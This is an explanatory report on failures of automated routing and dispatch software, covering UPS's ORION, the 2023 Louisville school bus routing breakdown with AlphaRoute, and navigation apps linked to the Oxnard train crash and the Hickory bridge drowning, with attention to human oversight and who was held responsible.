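# Failures of automated routing, dispatch and ordering in logistics, and who answered for them

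## How logistics software decides, and how people oversee it

Logistics is the work of getting goods and people to the right place at the right time, and software now makes many of its everyday decisions. Much of that software uses conventional optimisation, which takes in addresses, times and prices and picks the plan with the best score. Some also uses machine learning, which draws its rules from past records, usually to predict something such as a travel time or next week's sales. The newest systems are language-model agents, which use tools to pursue a goal and take a series of actions without anyone approving each one.

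The software in these cases makes four kinds of decisions. Route planning decides which vehicle makes which stops, and in what order, before any vehicle leaves. A school district in Louisville, Kentucky, planned its bus routes this way in 2023, and children got home hours late. Dispatch assigns jobs as they arise, such as sending an ambulance to an emergency call or a courier to deliver a meal. Pace-setting software sets how many items a warehouse worker must pick in an hour, or how many minutes a courier has for a delivery. Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" when software assigns, times, scores or disciplines workers. Ordering software decides how much of each product to buy and when. A shop that sells ten kettles a day and waits four days for a delivery has to reorder by the time forty are left, and earlier if it wants spare stock for a busy week.

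### A round of three stops

In an invented example, a van leaves its depot at 9:00 with parcels for a school, a pharmacy and a house, and the pharmacy must have its parcel by 9:30. The drive from the depot takes 10 minutes to the school and 20 minutes to either the pharmacy or the house. The drive between the school and the pharmacy takes 15 minutes, between the pharmacy and the house 10, and between the school and the house 20. The planner allows five minutes for each stop.

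An optimiser is software that searches for the plan with the best score among those that satisfy given rules. The score here, called the objective, is the number of minutes spent driving, including the drive back to the depot, and the optimiser makes it as small as it can. The 9:30 deadline is a constraint, a rule that a plan must satisfy. The five minutes are a parameter, a number that people supply and the software takes as given.

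| Order of stops | Minutes of driving | Arrival at the pharmacy | Meets the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| School, pharmacy, house | 55 | 9:30 | yes |
| House, pharmacy, school | 55 | 9:35 | no |
| Pharmacy, house, school | 60 | 9:20 | yes |
| School, house, pharmacy | 60 | 9:50 | no |
| Pharmacy, school, house | 75 | 9:20 | yes |
| House, school, pharmacy | 75 | 10:05 | no |

The optimiser picks the first row, which gets the van to the pharmacy with no time to spare. Going to the pharmacy first would add five minutes of driving and leave ten minutes in hand, but the objective doesn't count spare minutes. Those ten minutes are slack, meaning spare time, stock or capacity that lets a plan absorb delays and errors. Unless a constraint protects slack, software that minimises cost will remove it wherever it adds to the cost, even if nobody intends that. To get the ten minutes back, a planner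 has to write them into the rules, for instance by moving the deadline to 9:20.

The American parcel carrier UPS uses a routing system called ORION (On Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation) to tell drivers in what order to make the day's stops. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how planners can choose a time buffer for a congested route, which tightens the deadlines before they go into the algorithm.

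ORION's deadlines are also soft, so a plan may break them and incur a penalty. The objective adds up the cost of travel, the cost of drivers' waiting time, a penalty for lateness, and a penalty for serving a customer earlier or later in the sequence than a preferred range allows. The size of the lateness penalty can therefore determine whether a plan meets a deadline, and whoever sets it makes that decision, perhaps without noticing. Suppose the stop at the school really takes eight minutes and the planner corrects the parameter. The school-first order now reaches the pharmacy at 9:33. If a late minute counts the same as a minute of driving, that order scores 55 + 3 = 58, which still beats 60 for the best pharmacy-first order, so the optimiser schedules the pharmacy delivery late. If a late minute counts double, the school-first order scores 55 + 6 = 61 and the pharmacy goes first.

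Three stops can be visited in six possible orders. A UPS driver makes about 140 to 160 stops a day, and the number of possible orders for 140 stops has more than 240 digits, so no computer can check them all. ORION instead uses local search, which changes part of a route and looks for changes that improve the score. This is fast but may not find the best route. Holland and his co-authors, all UPS staff, concede that the algorithm "misses many elements that a human would easily notice".

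### Where the errors come from

People may give an optimiser the wrong objective. In the invented round, the firm cares most about the pharmacy but has asked the software to minimise driving. The data and parameters may also be wrong, like the five minutes at the school. Or the plan may be right on paper but impossible to carry out, because no van can stop outside a school at ten past nine. These distinctions matter for blame because different people are in a position to catch each error. Managers choose objectives, planners and suppliers maintain the data, and drivers are often the ones who know whether a van can stop.

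UPS ran into all three while building ORION. The cheapest route could zigzag across a busy road, which raises the risk of an accident, so the developers added a penalty for zigzags and left turns. The commercial map contained errors in customer locations, distances and travel times. The early routes did not account for how loaders had filled the van, so drivers would have had to hunt for parcels. They also had drivers delivering to businesses near the end of the day, when those businesses expected a collection. A test team followed the routes by car for several months and concluded that drivers could not use them. The company halted the tests and gave the developers twelve months to prove the idea or drop it.

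Besides better mathematics, the repair required rules for what made a good route. UPS had few written down after about a century of delivering parcels, so the team built routes by hand for one round in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, until it could state some. It then used past deliveries to limit how far each customer could move from their usual place in the sequence, and corrected the map with GPS positions from vans and handheld computers. Even after the team streamlined the work, preparing a route took one person six days on average. About 700 people were working full time on deployment when the paper appeared.

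By UPS's figures, ORION's savings were large. Holland and colleagues put its cost at $295 million and its savings by December 2015 at $320 million. They expected it to save $300–400 million and 100 million miles a year once all 55,000 American drivers were using it. A group that reports to the chief financial officer and had no stake in the project checked the savings, which is better than the project team checking its own work but is still an internal review. In January 2020 UPS still put the reduction at about 100 million miles a year. Supply Chain Dive reported that a UPS executive said at a 2021 investor event that the original system had saved eight miles per driver and that an upgrade was saving two to four. Eight miles a day for 55,000 drivers over 250 working days comes to 110 million miles a year, so UPS's figures are at least consistent.

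The upgrade turned ORION from a system that planned in the morning into one that could re-plan, or replace its plan when events made it out of date. UPS's 2026 press release *Proof Over Promises* describes a network with AI throughout "planning, routing and execution", but it does not mention ORION or give a figure for miles saved.

### Review, supervision and override

In prior review, a person checks the system's plan before it takes effect. In live supervision, a person watches the system at work and can step in. Override is a person's power and practical means to replace the system's decision. All three require time, information and authority, but in different proportions. A reviewer needs days, perhaps weeks, and some way to test the plan against street conditions. A supervisor needs accurate readings while there is still time to act. A driver who departs from the plan needs, most of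 all, assurance that a good reason for doing so will be accepted.

During ORION's development, a team reviewed it extensively by driving the routes, and could declare them unusable. Daily operation leaves less time for review. The software rebuilds every route once a minute during the roughly four hours of loading, while planners can watch the workload and move parcels between vans. But the driver leaves as soon as the last parcel is aboard. Holland and colleagues estimate that one idle minute per driver per day would cost UPS $15 million a year, so anyone is unlikely to study each finished route. Before the upgrade, a supervisor had to telephone a driver to add a collection, which was slow but gave the driver a chance to object. Now the software inserts the stop and reorders the rest.

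Drivers had a limited power to override the route by leaving the prescribed order, or "breaking trace". *Meet ORION* (2014), a warning from TDU, a dissident group in the drivers' union, says the company wanted drivers to follow the prescribed order 85 percent of the time and that managers called in those who fell short. This account shows how a target can discourage an override that the rules permit. The warning also describes routes that sent drivers the wrong way down one-way streets, but it is weak evidence of how often this happened, because TDU gives no count and was campaigning against UPS and the union's leaders. Drivers also had less information than planners. As deployment neared its end, Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* noted that the planners' tools included a map and estimated arrival times, while drivers on the road saw only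 the sequence of stops.

People with full authority can still make bad decisions when they have poor information. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They believed too much water was flowing, so they shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started.

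Even a well-informed person with enough time may approve a bad plan. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion when it is wrong. Another is approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on both and conclude that overseeing a system makes people worse at overseeing it. They connect both to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, which she called an irony of automation, that the more a system does by itself, the less practised its operator is when it fails.

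That position paper gathers evidence for a thesis, and much of its recent evidence concerns people who use language models to write code or prose. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes most research on oversight as conceptual or narrow. It reports interviews with 17 software developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers used shortcuts such as treating passed tests as proof that code was correct. They also did a good deal of their oversight before the software ran, by setting limits and working out plans with it, much as a UPS planner chooses a time buffer. None of this evidence measures how often dispatchers approve bad routes, but the mechanism is plausible wherever a person sees hundreds of sound proposals for every faulty one.

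### Who answers for it

The person nominally in charge of an automated system often gets the blame for failing to stop it. Elish calls this position the moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator, who may have had little control, absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking had been disabled.

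Blame does not always fall this way. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. The cases became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a handful of accidents are too few to show how common the pattern is.

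Companies and individuals can be held formally responsible in several ways. A customer can claim compensation under a contract if a supplier's system does not do what the supplier promised. In negligence, an injured person can claim from someone who owed them reasonable care and failed to take it, which may include a firm that hired a contractor it should have known to be unsafe. Vicarious liability makes one party, usually an employer, liable for harm that another causes while acting on its behalf, so liability can depend heavily on whether a driver works for the company whose parcels are in the van or for a separate delivery contractor. Regulators can fine a company, or order it to change a system, without waiting for a victim to sue. Officials in public bodies can lose their posts, though this does not compensate the people harmed.

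### How the cases were chosen

Each of the cases that follow is drawn from an official inquiry, an audit, a court, a regulator or a published experiment. These sources make it possible to trace what the software computed and who could have intervened, but they also skew the selection. Inquiries follow deaths, large losses and public anger, so minor failures, such as a van route that wastes twenty minutes, go unexamined. Public authorities and large companies also leave records that small hauliers do not. Published accounts of successes are skewed in the software's favour. UPS employees, for example, wrote the fullest account of ORION for a prize competition. The cases therefore give no failure rate, because they include no count of the systems that ran without incident or of the mistakes human planners would have made in their place.

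## School bus routes in Louisville, 2023

Louisville's school district, Jefferson County Public Schools, began its school year on Wednesday 9 August 2023 with new bus routes. AlphaRoute, a company in Waltham, Massachusetts, had designed them with optimisation software so that the district could manage with fewer drivers. Buses failed to pick up some children in the morning, and others did not get home until nearly 10 p.m. The district then closed its schools. Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023) reported in *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids* that pupils would begin a staggered return on Friday 18 August, after missing more than a week of lessons.

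The delays affected many routes. On 9 August, 68 percent of the morning school arrivals recorded by the district's GPS system came after the opening bell. In the afternoon, 57 percent of recorded arrivals came after dismissal, and 16 percent came more than 45 minutes after it. Some of these readings may be false, because the district had set up the system's virtual boundaries badly and some transfer depots are close to schools.

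The GPS figures come from *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit published in March 2024 that the school board commissioned from the consultancy Prismatic Services. Prismatic conducted 101 interviews, visited 32 schools and received survey replies from 109 principals. Its evidence has gaps because few staff had kept notes of meetings and some feared retaliation for talking to the auditors, who often had to rely on memory.

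AlphaRoute objects to both the audit and the auditor. Its chief executive, John Hanlon, told LPM News, the newsroom of Louisville's public radio stations, that Prismatic was a competitor with an interest in misrepresenting his company's work. Prismatic's founder, Tatia Prieto, answered that her firm sold neither algorithms nor routing software and had declared its work for another district when it bid. But Prismatic does advise districts on routes and start times, and after Prieto presented the audit, several board members were interested in hiring the firm to help with the next year's routes. That is a reason to treat Prismatic's estimates and judgements with care, though it matters less for the spreadsheets, contracts and GPS records that the audit reproduces.

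### More journeys, fewer drivers

The district ended the 2022–23 school year with 731 bus routes. Since November 2022, its staff had expected to start the next year with about 550 drivers. The board had also adopted a school choice plan that would need more buses. The plan let certain children in West Louisville, who until then could only attend a school far away, choose one close to home. Pupils already enrolled could stay where they were until they moved up to middle or high school, so for several years the buses would have to serve two sets of boundaries at once. Staff estimated that the plan would need 100 extra routes, while AlphaRoute estimated 125 from its modelling. Prismatic found no sign that anyone had shown the board either figure.

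Staggered start times let a bus deliver one group of children and go back for another. AlphaRoute proposed to choose the start times and the routes together. Most schools would open at 7:40, 8:40 or 9:40, and a few dozen at six other times. In early July 2023, the company told the district that its plan needed 567 buses.

AlphaRoute advertised machine learning as well as mathematical models, but the process Prismatic describes is conventional optimisation. The district filled in a form with its objectives and constraints, and the software searched for start times and routes that fit them. The district gave its main aim as "increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", and also mentioned later starts for teenagers, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's note in reply begins "reduce bus count". Somebody had to turn the district's aim into a quantity before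 an optimiser could use it, and with so few drivers the number of buses was the obvious choice. That choice also led the software to favour longer rides and tighter timetables wherever they saved a bus.

### The numbers on the form

The form also had questions about parameters. The district filled in several scenarios, and Prismatic compared the district's answers for one of them with the figures AlphaRoute later noted.

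| Parameter | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | 60 seconds? | 30 seconds |
| Time for each pupil getting on or off | 10 seconds? | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | 15–20 minutes? | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | "probably" 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the dismissal bell | ideally 15–20 minutes, though some could come later | 0 minutes |
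| Longest ride | 60 minutes in the past, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |
| Most middle-school pupils on a bus | 66, ideally fewer | 60 |
| Most high-school pupils on a bus | 66, ideally fewer | 55 |

(Magnet schools offer special programmes and draw pupils from across the district.)

The district wrote the question marks. Prismatic thinks they probably show that whoever filled in the form did not know what figures the district was using, which seems reasonable. AlphaRoute then halved two of these guesses and cut the third to five minutes. Prismatic gives no reason for the changes, and AlphaRoute's objections, as LPM reported them, concern other findings. The smaller loads made it harder to save buses, and they weaken Prismatic's complaint that AlphaRoute ignored crowding. The other changes made it easier to save buses on paper but, in Prismatic's view, probably made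 it harder for drivers to finish their routes on time.

For a run with 12 stops and 50 pupils, the district's figures allow 12 × 60 seconds for the stops and 50 × 10 seconds for the pupils, a total of 1,220 seconds, or about 20 minutes. AlphaRoute's figures allow 610 seconds, or about 10 minutes. If the district had guessed right, a driver following AlphaRoute's timetable would reach the school about ten minutes late, even without traffic delays.

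The driver would then start the second run ten minutes late and lose ten more. If the timetable has no gap between runs, the delay grows like this:

| Run | Delay on reaching the school | If the plan allowed 5 minutes before the bell | If the plan allowed 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 minutes | 5 minutes late | 5 minutes early |
| Second | 20 minutes | 15 minutes late | 5 minutes late |
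| Third | 30 minutes | 25 minutes late | 15 minutes late |

Before 2023, most of the district's drivers made two runs in the morning and two in the afternoon. By Prismatic's count in January 2024, 358 of the 554 morning buses had three runs and another 24 had four or five. In the afternoon, 324 of 564 buses had four or five. The added runs created far more opportunity for delays to pile up, and the plan had removed much of the slack that might have absorbed them. Superintendent Marty Pollio told reporters in August 2023 that the old schedule had some room for error and the new one had none.

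The GPS records fit this pattern. On the morning of 9 August, 45 percent of recorded arrivals were late at schools that opened at 7:40, 74 percent at 8:40 schools, and 82 percent at 9:40 schools. But nobody has measured how much of the delay came from the stop times. Drivers were also on unfamiliar roads, and some runs had a margin of more than five minutes because the plan let buses arrive well before the bell. The following January, Prismatic's observers saw late buses at ten of the twelve schools they watched in the morning, with no clear difference between the three start times.

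Depending on the scenario, the district's answers let buses drop children off 40 minutes to an hour before school and collect them as long after it. Some staff told Prismatic they thought they had made clear to AlphaRoute that 40 minutes was for exceptional cases, but the company's draft of January 2023 treated it as generally acceptable. An optimiser can keep such waits exceptional only if its rules limit them, for example by capping how many runs may use the full allowance or penalising each run that does. Without such a rule, the software will use a 40-minute wait wherever it saves a bus. The plan also had some buses collecting from two or more schools that closed at the same minute, so some children would have to wait at school even if every bus ran exactly to schedule.

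The plan also did not use counts of how many children took the bus. AlphaRoute asked for ridership data in June 2023, after the start times had been fixed, and the district seems to have sent a list of all eligible pupils. District leaders told Prismatic that they did not count riders regularly, and one said they went by "gut feeling". Drivers counted about 51,000 riders in December 2023, compared with nearly 63,000 eligible pupils. Districts that know their ridership can assign more pupils to a bus than it has seats, as airlines overbook flights. Anne Arundel County in Maryland, which Prismatic advised, did this and served about 64,000 eligible pupils with 519 buses and three start times.

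The missing counts do not straightforwardly explain why the buses were late. Children who stay at home take no time to board, so planning for too many should, if anything, have left drivers with spare time at some stops. But the empty seats meant the district needed more buses than it might have otherwise, which left fewer to cover delays elsewhere. District staff rejected the comparison with Anne Arundel for a different reason, saying the audit makes that county look much larger than theirs because its area figure includes a good deal of Chesapeake Bay.

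### Routes that changed by the afternoon

In most years, a Louisville driver's afternoon run was the morning run in reverse. AlphaRoute proposed dropping this rule, a change known as un-mirroring, which meant that children who rode together in the morning might go home on two or three different buses. The company believed this would save 10 percent of the buses but, according to Prismatic, offered no evidence. The district had agreed in some scenarios to un-mirroring as needed to reduce the number of buses, and in others had asked only to compare the savings. In one chapter the audit estimates that un-mirroring affected more than 80 percent of routes, and in another as many as 90 percent.

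This made later corrections much harder. A coordinator at one bus compound who found a child without a stop could add it to the morning run, but had no easy way to tell which compound ran the matching afternoon bus. Buses also drove 45 percent more miles in December 2023 than in December 2022, over the same number of school days. Un-mirroring was probably not the only cause, because the new plan also made much less use of depots, where children from one neighbourhood change to buses for different schools. Prismatic estimates that at least half of the runs used depots before the new plan and under a fifth did afterwards, but it could find no record of why.

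Some of the stops were dangerous. One required two pupils to cross Bardstown Road, a large road, where there was no crosswalk. Another required a child to cross a 35 mph road, also without a crosswalk, and a third sent a child past shops and their driveways along a path that had no pavement in places. The audit lists more examples in an appendix titled "Unsafe AR Stops" (AR stands for AlphaRoute) but gives no total, so it is hard to say how common they were. The form set a limit on how far a child could walk. Software with only that limit cannot distinguish between two stops at the same distance, even if a busy road lies on the way to one of them.

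The new route sheets made things harder for drivers too. They were more than 30 pages long, up from about 12, and left out directions from the compound to the first stop. Some had drivers turn round in the middle of a street, and others took buses over the river into Indiana and back. Drivers got no more than the usual time to practise.

### The 5,000 extra stops

Between July and the start of school, district staff added about 5,000 stops to the 33,363 in AlphaRoute's plan. The company and the auditors disagree about why. AlphaRoute said after the failure that staff had added stops without updating travel times or adjusting the affected buses' later trips. Pollio accepted this at the time and explained that new pupils had enrolled and parents had asked for different stops.

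Prismatic concluded that many of the additions corrected AlphaRoute's omissions. It said the plan had no stops for about 1,500 pupils who were staying at their old schools, left other pupils with only a morning or an afternoon stop, and treated some daycare centres as home addresses. On 9 August one bus dropped off 40 pupils half a mile from their daycare. The auditors also wrote that the plan had overlooked two schools, Byck Elementary and W.E.B. DuBois Academy. Hanlon called this "100% untrue" and said that fewer than 100 pupils lacked a morning or afternoon stop.

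Prismatic's figures give some reason to doubt the larger claim. Its estimates of the stops needed to repair each fault total 5,018, and the actual increase was 5,026. That leaves eight stops for everything else, although the district approved more than 6,000 applications for school places in July and August. Eight is hardly believable, even if most of those children could use existing stops. Some categories may overlap, or some estimates may be too high. The auditors say in one place that the plan "overlooked" the two schools and in another that it "mostly excluded" them.

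Both explanations could be true, since staff may have needed to add the stops and still broken the timetable by doing so. A minute added to a bus's first run also delays its second and third, so each change meant re-planning all of that bus's runs. The coordinators had only brief training in AlphaRoute's software and worked largely by hand, using Google Maps or Waze to guess the extra minutes. That can work for a few routes, but they had thousands of stops to add.

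### Why the warnings did not stop the launch

The district normally finished most of its routes by early July and kept the rest of the month for corrections. It had expected AlphaRoute's ordinary routes in March and its special education routes in May. The final files came around 17 July, 23 days before school started. An AlphaRoute representative later told the auditors that the files were meant to be only about 80 percent complete.

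Hanlon disputes this timeline. He told LPM News that his company meant the package it delivered in May to be final, but that the district then asked for a new solution and took until mid-June to send the data. Emails that LPM obtained show that a district manager sent data on 13 June, under the subject line "Data for Alpha Route Final Scenario". In LPM News' *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024), Prieto replied that the May files were incomplete and that the company had shared them so that staff could look at where the stops were. A district email from May partly supports her, since it calls the delivery a "first round of routing". The June emails support Hanlon's claim that a late request from the district contributed to the delay. The contract gave no date for the final routes, so it does not resolve the dispute.

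A review by people who knew the roads would have been valuable much earlier. The transport department's staff had more than a century of combined experience but took almost no part in the planning. The department's director asked to join and was refused. The chief operations officer at the time told the auditors that he was not allowed to bring the director to planning meetings with the superintendent. Instead, the head of the district's mapping department, who had once worked in transport, and a retired chief of staff dealt with AlphaRoute. Some staff defended this arrangement, saying that the director was fairly new and had other problems to deal with, or that transport specialists would not be objective.

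Even the few people involved in the process had little to examine. In January 2023 AlphaRoute sent them a list of start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road. A note mentioned longer walks and rides, but not how much longer or for how many children. Aaron Schecter, who studies automation bias at the University of Georgia, told Loller and colleagues that people had trusted AI to be a "magic fix", though he had not evaluated the technology. That may be true of the leaders who bought the plan, but the coordinators and principals spotted the faults as soon as they saw the routes.

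In Prismatic's survey, 77 percent of the principals who answered said they had "many concerns" when they first saw their routes, and most of those with concerns had told a superior. The survey took place at least four months after the failure, so hindsight may have affected the answers, but documents from the time support them. Shortly before school started, an internal "blue and white report" listed more than 70 schools where leaders could expect buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. One school's team pointed out that buses would not arrive until more than an hour after dismissal. Central office told them, in effect, to see what happened on the first day.

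Prismatic identifies no meeting at which leaders weighed these warnings and decided to go ahead. They probably went ahead because by late July they had no other plan. The board had approved the new start times in March. The old routes served different start times and boundaries, and needed far more drivers than the district had. Prismatic found no backup plan for late delivery, so the remaining choices were to postpone the start of school or to hope that staff could fix enough of the routes. The district had planned to begin with a small number of schools in August 2022, which might have revealed the faults a year earlier and with less disruption, but it dropped that trial and changed everything at once.

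The warnings also failed to reach anyone likely to postpone the opening. Principals entered their complaints in a shared spreadsheet and doubted that anyone was tallying them. Board members said they heard of no problems before school started. Buses were forecast to run 20 to 30 minutes late, which may not have seemed disastrous in a district where most principals said some buses had routinely been late for dismissal the year before. UPS had let the people who test-drove ORION's early routes declare them unusable, and had then given the developers another year. The coordinators in Louisville could only keep repairing the routes, which they did for 35 days without a day off.

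### Who answered for it

Pollio publicly took responsibility and said he would not blame the company. He was still superintendent when the district responded to the audit in 2024. A new chief operations officer took over, and James Craig, the board's vice-chair, said in LPM News' *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout* that Pollio had assured board members he now had the right person in that post. The auditors could recommend changes but could not punish anyone.

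The district paid AlphaRoute in full for its contracts since 2021, which totaled $858,167. Prismatic faults the district for writing them so loosely that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, or by when. The board's papers listed one agreement, worth $150,000, as a "data privacy agreement". On 15 August 2023, six days after the failure, the district ordered routing software and support for $242,000 from a competitor, Education Logistics. By January 2024 AlphaRoute was preparing to withdraw access to its software because the district did not seem to be using it. The routes remained in use, however, and three-quarters of the principals surveyed that winter said transport was worse than the year before.

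Pupils suffered most. In April 2024 the board approved a proposal to end bus service for most magnet school pupils, so that the remaining drivers could serve neighbourhood schools reliably. Prismatic had advised against this as inequitable, since some families could not drive their children themselves. Prieto told the board that the district was only 17 drivers short and could still improve its routes. Rob Fulk, the new chief operations officer, called the figure "patently false" and said that his staff had already trimmed about as much as they could. Craig thought it would be negligent to start another year with more routes than drivers. Prieto later cited the cuts as evidence that AlphaRoute's work was at fault, arguing that the district would otherwise hardly have needed such a drastic step, but a shortage of drivers could have forced the same cuts even with perfect routes.

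District leaders were angry at the auditor but agreed with all but one of her recommendations. LPM News' *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* describes their 20-page reply. The exception was a recommendation on managing contracts, which the leaders thought they already followed. They had hired most of a new in-house routing team and begun to install an integrated system of cameras, GPS and routing software. They were also drafting rules requiring staff to document why a contract should go to a single company without bids. Fulk said that the transport department now took part in every discussion of solutions. But work on the routes for 2024–25 was already weeks behind.

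### The same company in Ohio and Boston

Two Ohio districts had trouble with AlphaRoute before Louisville did. Columbus started using its routes in autumn 2022 under a three-year, $1.6 million contract. The district told Loller and colleagues that it could not adjust routes quickly with the company's software, and it went back to its previous supplier midway through the year. The software does seem to have been a cause in Columbus, though the complaint was about changing routes rather than calculating them. Cincinnati hired AlphaRoute for $150,000 in April 2022 and kept it for less than a year. District staff were unhappy with the recommendations, redid the routes and checked every stop in person. The district did not explain in its statement whether the software, the data or the instructions were at fault.

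Prismatic criticises Louisville for never checking AlphaRoute's references, and notes that the cities of the two Ohio districts that hired the company are within a day's drive. Louisville signed its first contract in June 2021, before either district had hired AlphaRoute, so calling them then would have revealed nothing. But it could have learned something by calling before it signed further agreements in November 2022 and March 2023, when Columbus was already having problems.

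Louisville would have benefited from consulting Boston at the start. AlphaRoute grew out of work by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Boston's schools, where Hanlon had been chief operating officer. News reports at the time credited the researchers with helping Boston cut 50 buses and save $5 million. Boston did not adopt their recommended start times, and a spokesman said in 2023 that the district had only ever made limited use of routing software. Transport officials there had also checked and adjusted the researchers' routes before buses used them.

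## Navigation apps that sent drivers onto railway tracks and broken bridges

Transport officials in Boston could study a route before any bus ran it. A driver following a phone gets a route that software worked out seconds earlier and nobody else has checked. The driver may be tired, or on an unfamiliar road in the dark. The software finds the route by conventional optimisation, usually to minimise travel time, though a provider may use machine learning to predict traffic.

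### The truck on the line at Oxnard

At 5:44 a.m. on 24 February 2015, a commuter train heading for Los Angeles hit a service truck stuck on the track at Oxnard, California. The truck's driver, who had been using Google Maps on his phone, had already got out and run. All four coaches derailed and three rolled over. The train's engineer died of his injuries a week later, and 32 other people on board were hurt.

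The route seems to have been correct. The driver told police he had meant to turn right into East Fifth Street, but he turned 57 feet too soon, at the level crossing, and drove about 80 feet along the railway before the truck got stuck. At 20 mph, a truck covers 57 feet in about two seconds. One guess reported in Fortune (2015) is that such turns happen because drivers misjudge the distance to a turn when the device announces it.

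The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, put most weight on fatigue. According to the NTSB's *Train and Truck Crash on Railroad Right-of-Way and Subsequent Fire*, the driver had gone on duty in Arizona at 5:51 the previous morning and set off at 1 p.m. on what should have been a six-hour trip. A damaged radiator delayed him by four and a half hours, and then another vehicle sideswiped his truck in Los Angeles. When he reached his supervisor by phone about that collision at 2:07 a.m., he had been on duty for more than 20 hours, and his employer, a farming business, had a chance to tell him to stop for the night. Federal rules limit commercial drivers to 14 hours on duty, 11 of them at the wheel, but the business had not realised that the rules covered its mechanics' trucks.

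The crossing had gates, warning lights, signs and road markings, and the signals worked. The gates were up and the lights were off when he arrived because no train was near. A sign 208 feet before the track required drivers in the right-hand lane to turn right, and the first opening they reached was the railway. The NTSB lists this sign without criticising it. In 2010 another driver had turned right from the same road onto the same track, and a train had struck her car at low speed.

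Six months after the 2015 collision, Oxnard and the Union Pacific railroad extended the white line at the edge of the road to the track and put up reflective posts beside it. New York State had done much the same at Mount Kisco after two accidents in 2008, in which navigation devices had guided drivers onto the tracks. This cheap precaution had existed for years before the Oxnard collision, and the city had already received one warning that it might need it.

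The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's mistaken turn, due to acute fatigue and unfamiliarity with the area. It also concluded that he would have been less likely to make the mistake if his app had included the crossing. This judgement is reasonable but hard to test, and the driver declined to speak to the investigators. Police took him into custody after the crash. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages.

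### Fourteen letters

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2016), a set of letters dated 19 December, asked 14 navigation and mapping organisations to add data on level crossings to their applications and to reply within 90 days. The recipients were Google, Apple, Microsoft, MapQuest, Garmin, TomTom, HERE, INRIX, Omnitracs, OpenStreetMap US, Sensys Networks, StreetLight Data, Teletrac and UPS. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so the recipients were not legally required to comply.

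Google agreed in June 2015 to use the Federal Railroad Administration's records of about 250,000 public and private crossings. By April 2016 Apple, Garmin, HERE and TomTom had agreed too, though several companies put other projects first. The government was responsible for part of the early delay because it was still checking its crossing data for accuracy in June 2016.

Three years later, the makers of the large phone apps had still not acted. Engadget's *Navigation apps still lack railroad safety info the NTSB requested* (2019) reported that only Garmin and TomTom had complied. According to The Map Room's *Tech Companies Ignore NTSB Request to Add Railway Crossings to Their Maps*, UPS said its own navigation system included crossings, while Apple, HERE, MapQuest and Microsoft had not answered the NTSB. In its 2017 answer, Google described a "balancing act" between adding features and overcrowding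 the map, TechSpot reported. Sarah Feinberg, who had led the railroad administration at the time of the Oxnard crash, called the companies' inaction "tantamount to gross negligence".

Overcrowding is a weak reason to leave out the crossing data, because an app could limit its warnings to places like Oxnard, where the danger came from a turn just beyond the track. Google's concern does justify designing the alert carefully, since drivers may stop noticing one that sounds at every crossing.

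The NTSB tracks each recipient's response separately. In a March 2023 letter, its chair, Homendy (2023), classified the recommendation to OpenStreetMap US as "Closed—Acceptable Action" because the project's volunteers and partner companies had been updating crossings systematically since 2017. The press counts from 2019 are too old to show what the other companies' apps do now.

### How a missing bridge stays on the map

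Navigation software stores the road network as a graph, in which junctions are nodes and the stretches of road between them are links. Each link has a travel time and may be marked one-way. To find a route, an algorithm adds up the times along possible chains of links and returns the quickest.

If a house is six minutes from the main road over a bridge and ten minutes by the way round, the software will route drivers over the bridge. If the bridge falls down, it will keep doing so until somebody deletes the bridge's link from the map data or marks it closed. A better algorithm would make the same choice, because the bridge is still the faster route in the data. The wrong parameter in the earlier van example made the plan late, whereas this wrong entry makes the plan impossible to drive. The more useful the bridge used to be, the more journeys the software will send over it.

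A road graph can leave out a railway and still produce a correct route over a level crossing, because cars do not travel along railways. At Oxnard, the software lacked a fact that would have helped the driver follow a good route, whereas the family of the man who died at Hickory, North Carolina, says the route itself was bad.

### The bridge at Hickory

Philip Paxson, a medical device salesman, drowned on 30 September 2022 on his way home from his daughter's ninth birthday party. It was dark and raining, and he did not know the neighbourhood. His Jeep went off the edge of a bridge over Snow Creek that a storm had washed out in July 2013, fell about 20 feet and landed upside down in the water.

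His family says that Google Maps directed him over the bridge. In *'Little regard for human life'*, the local television station WCNC Charlotte compared a MapQuest screenshot, which showed a gap where the bridge had been, with a Google Maps screenshot, which showed a continuous road. The screenshots are from 2023, so they don't prove what either app displayed a year earlier, but they suggest that a map company could find out about the collapse.

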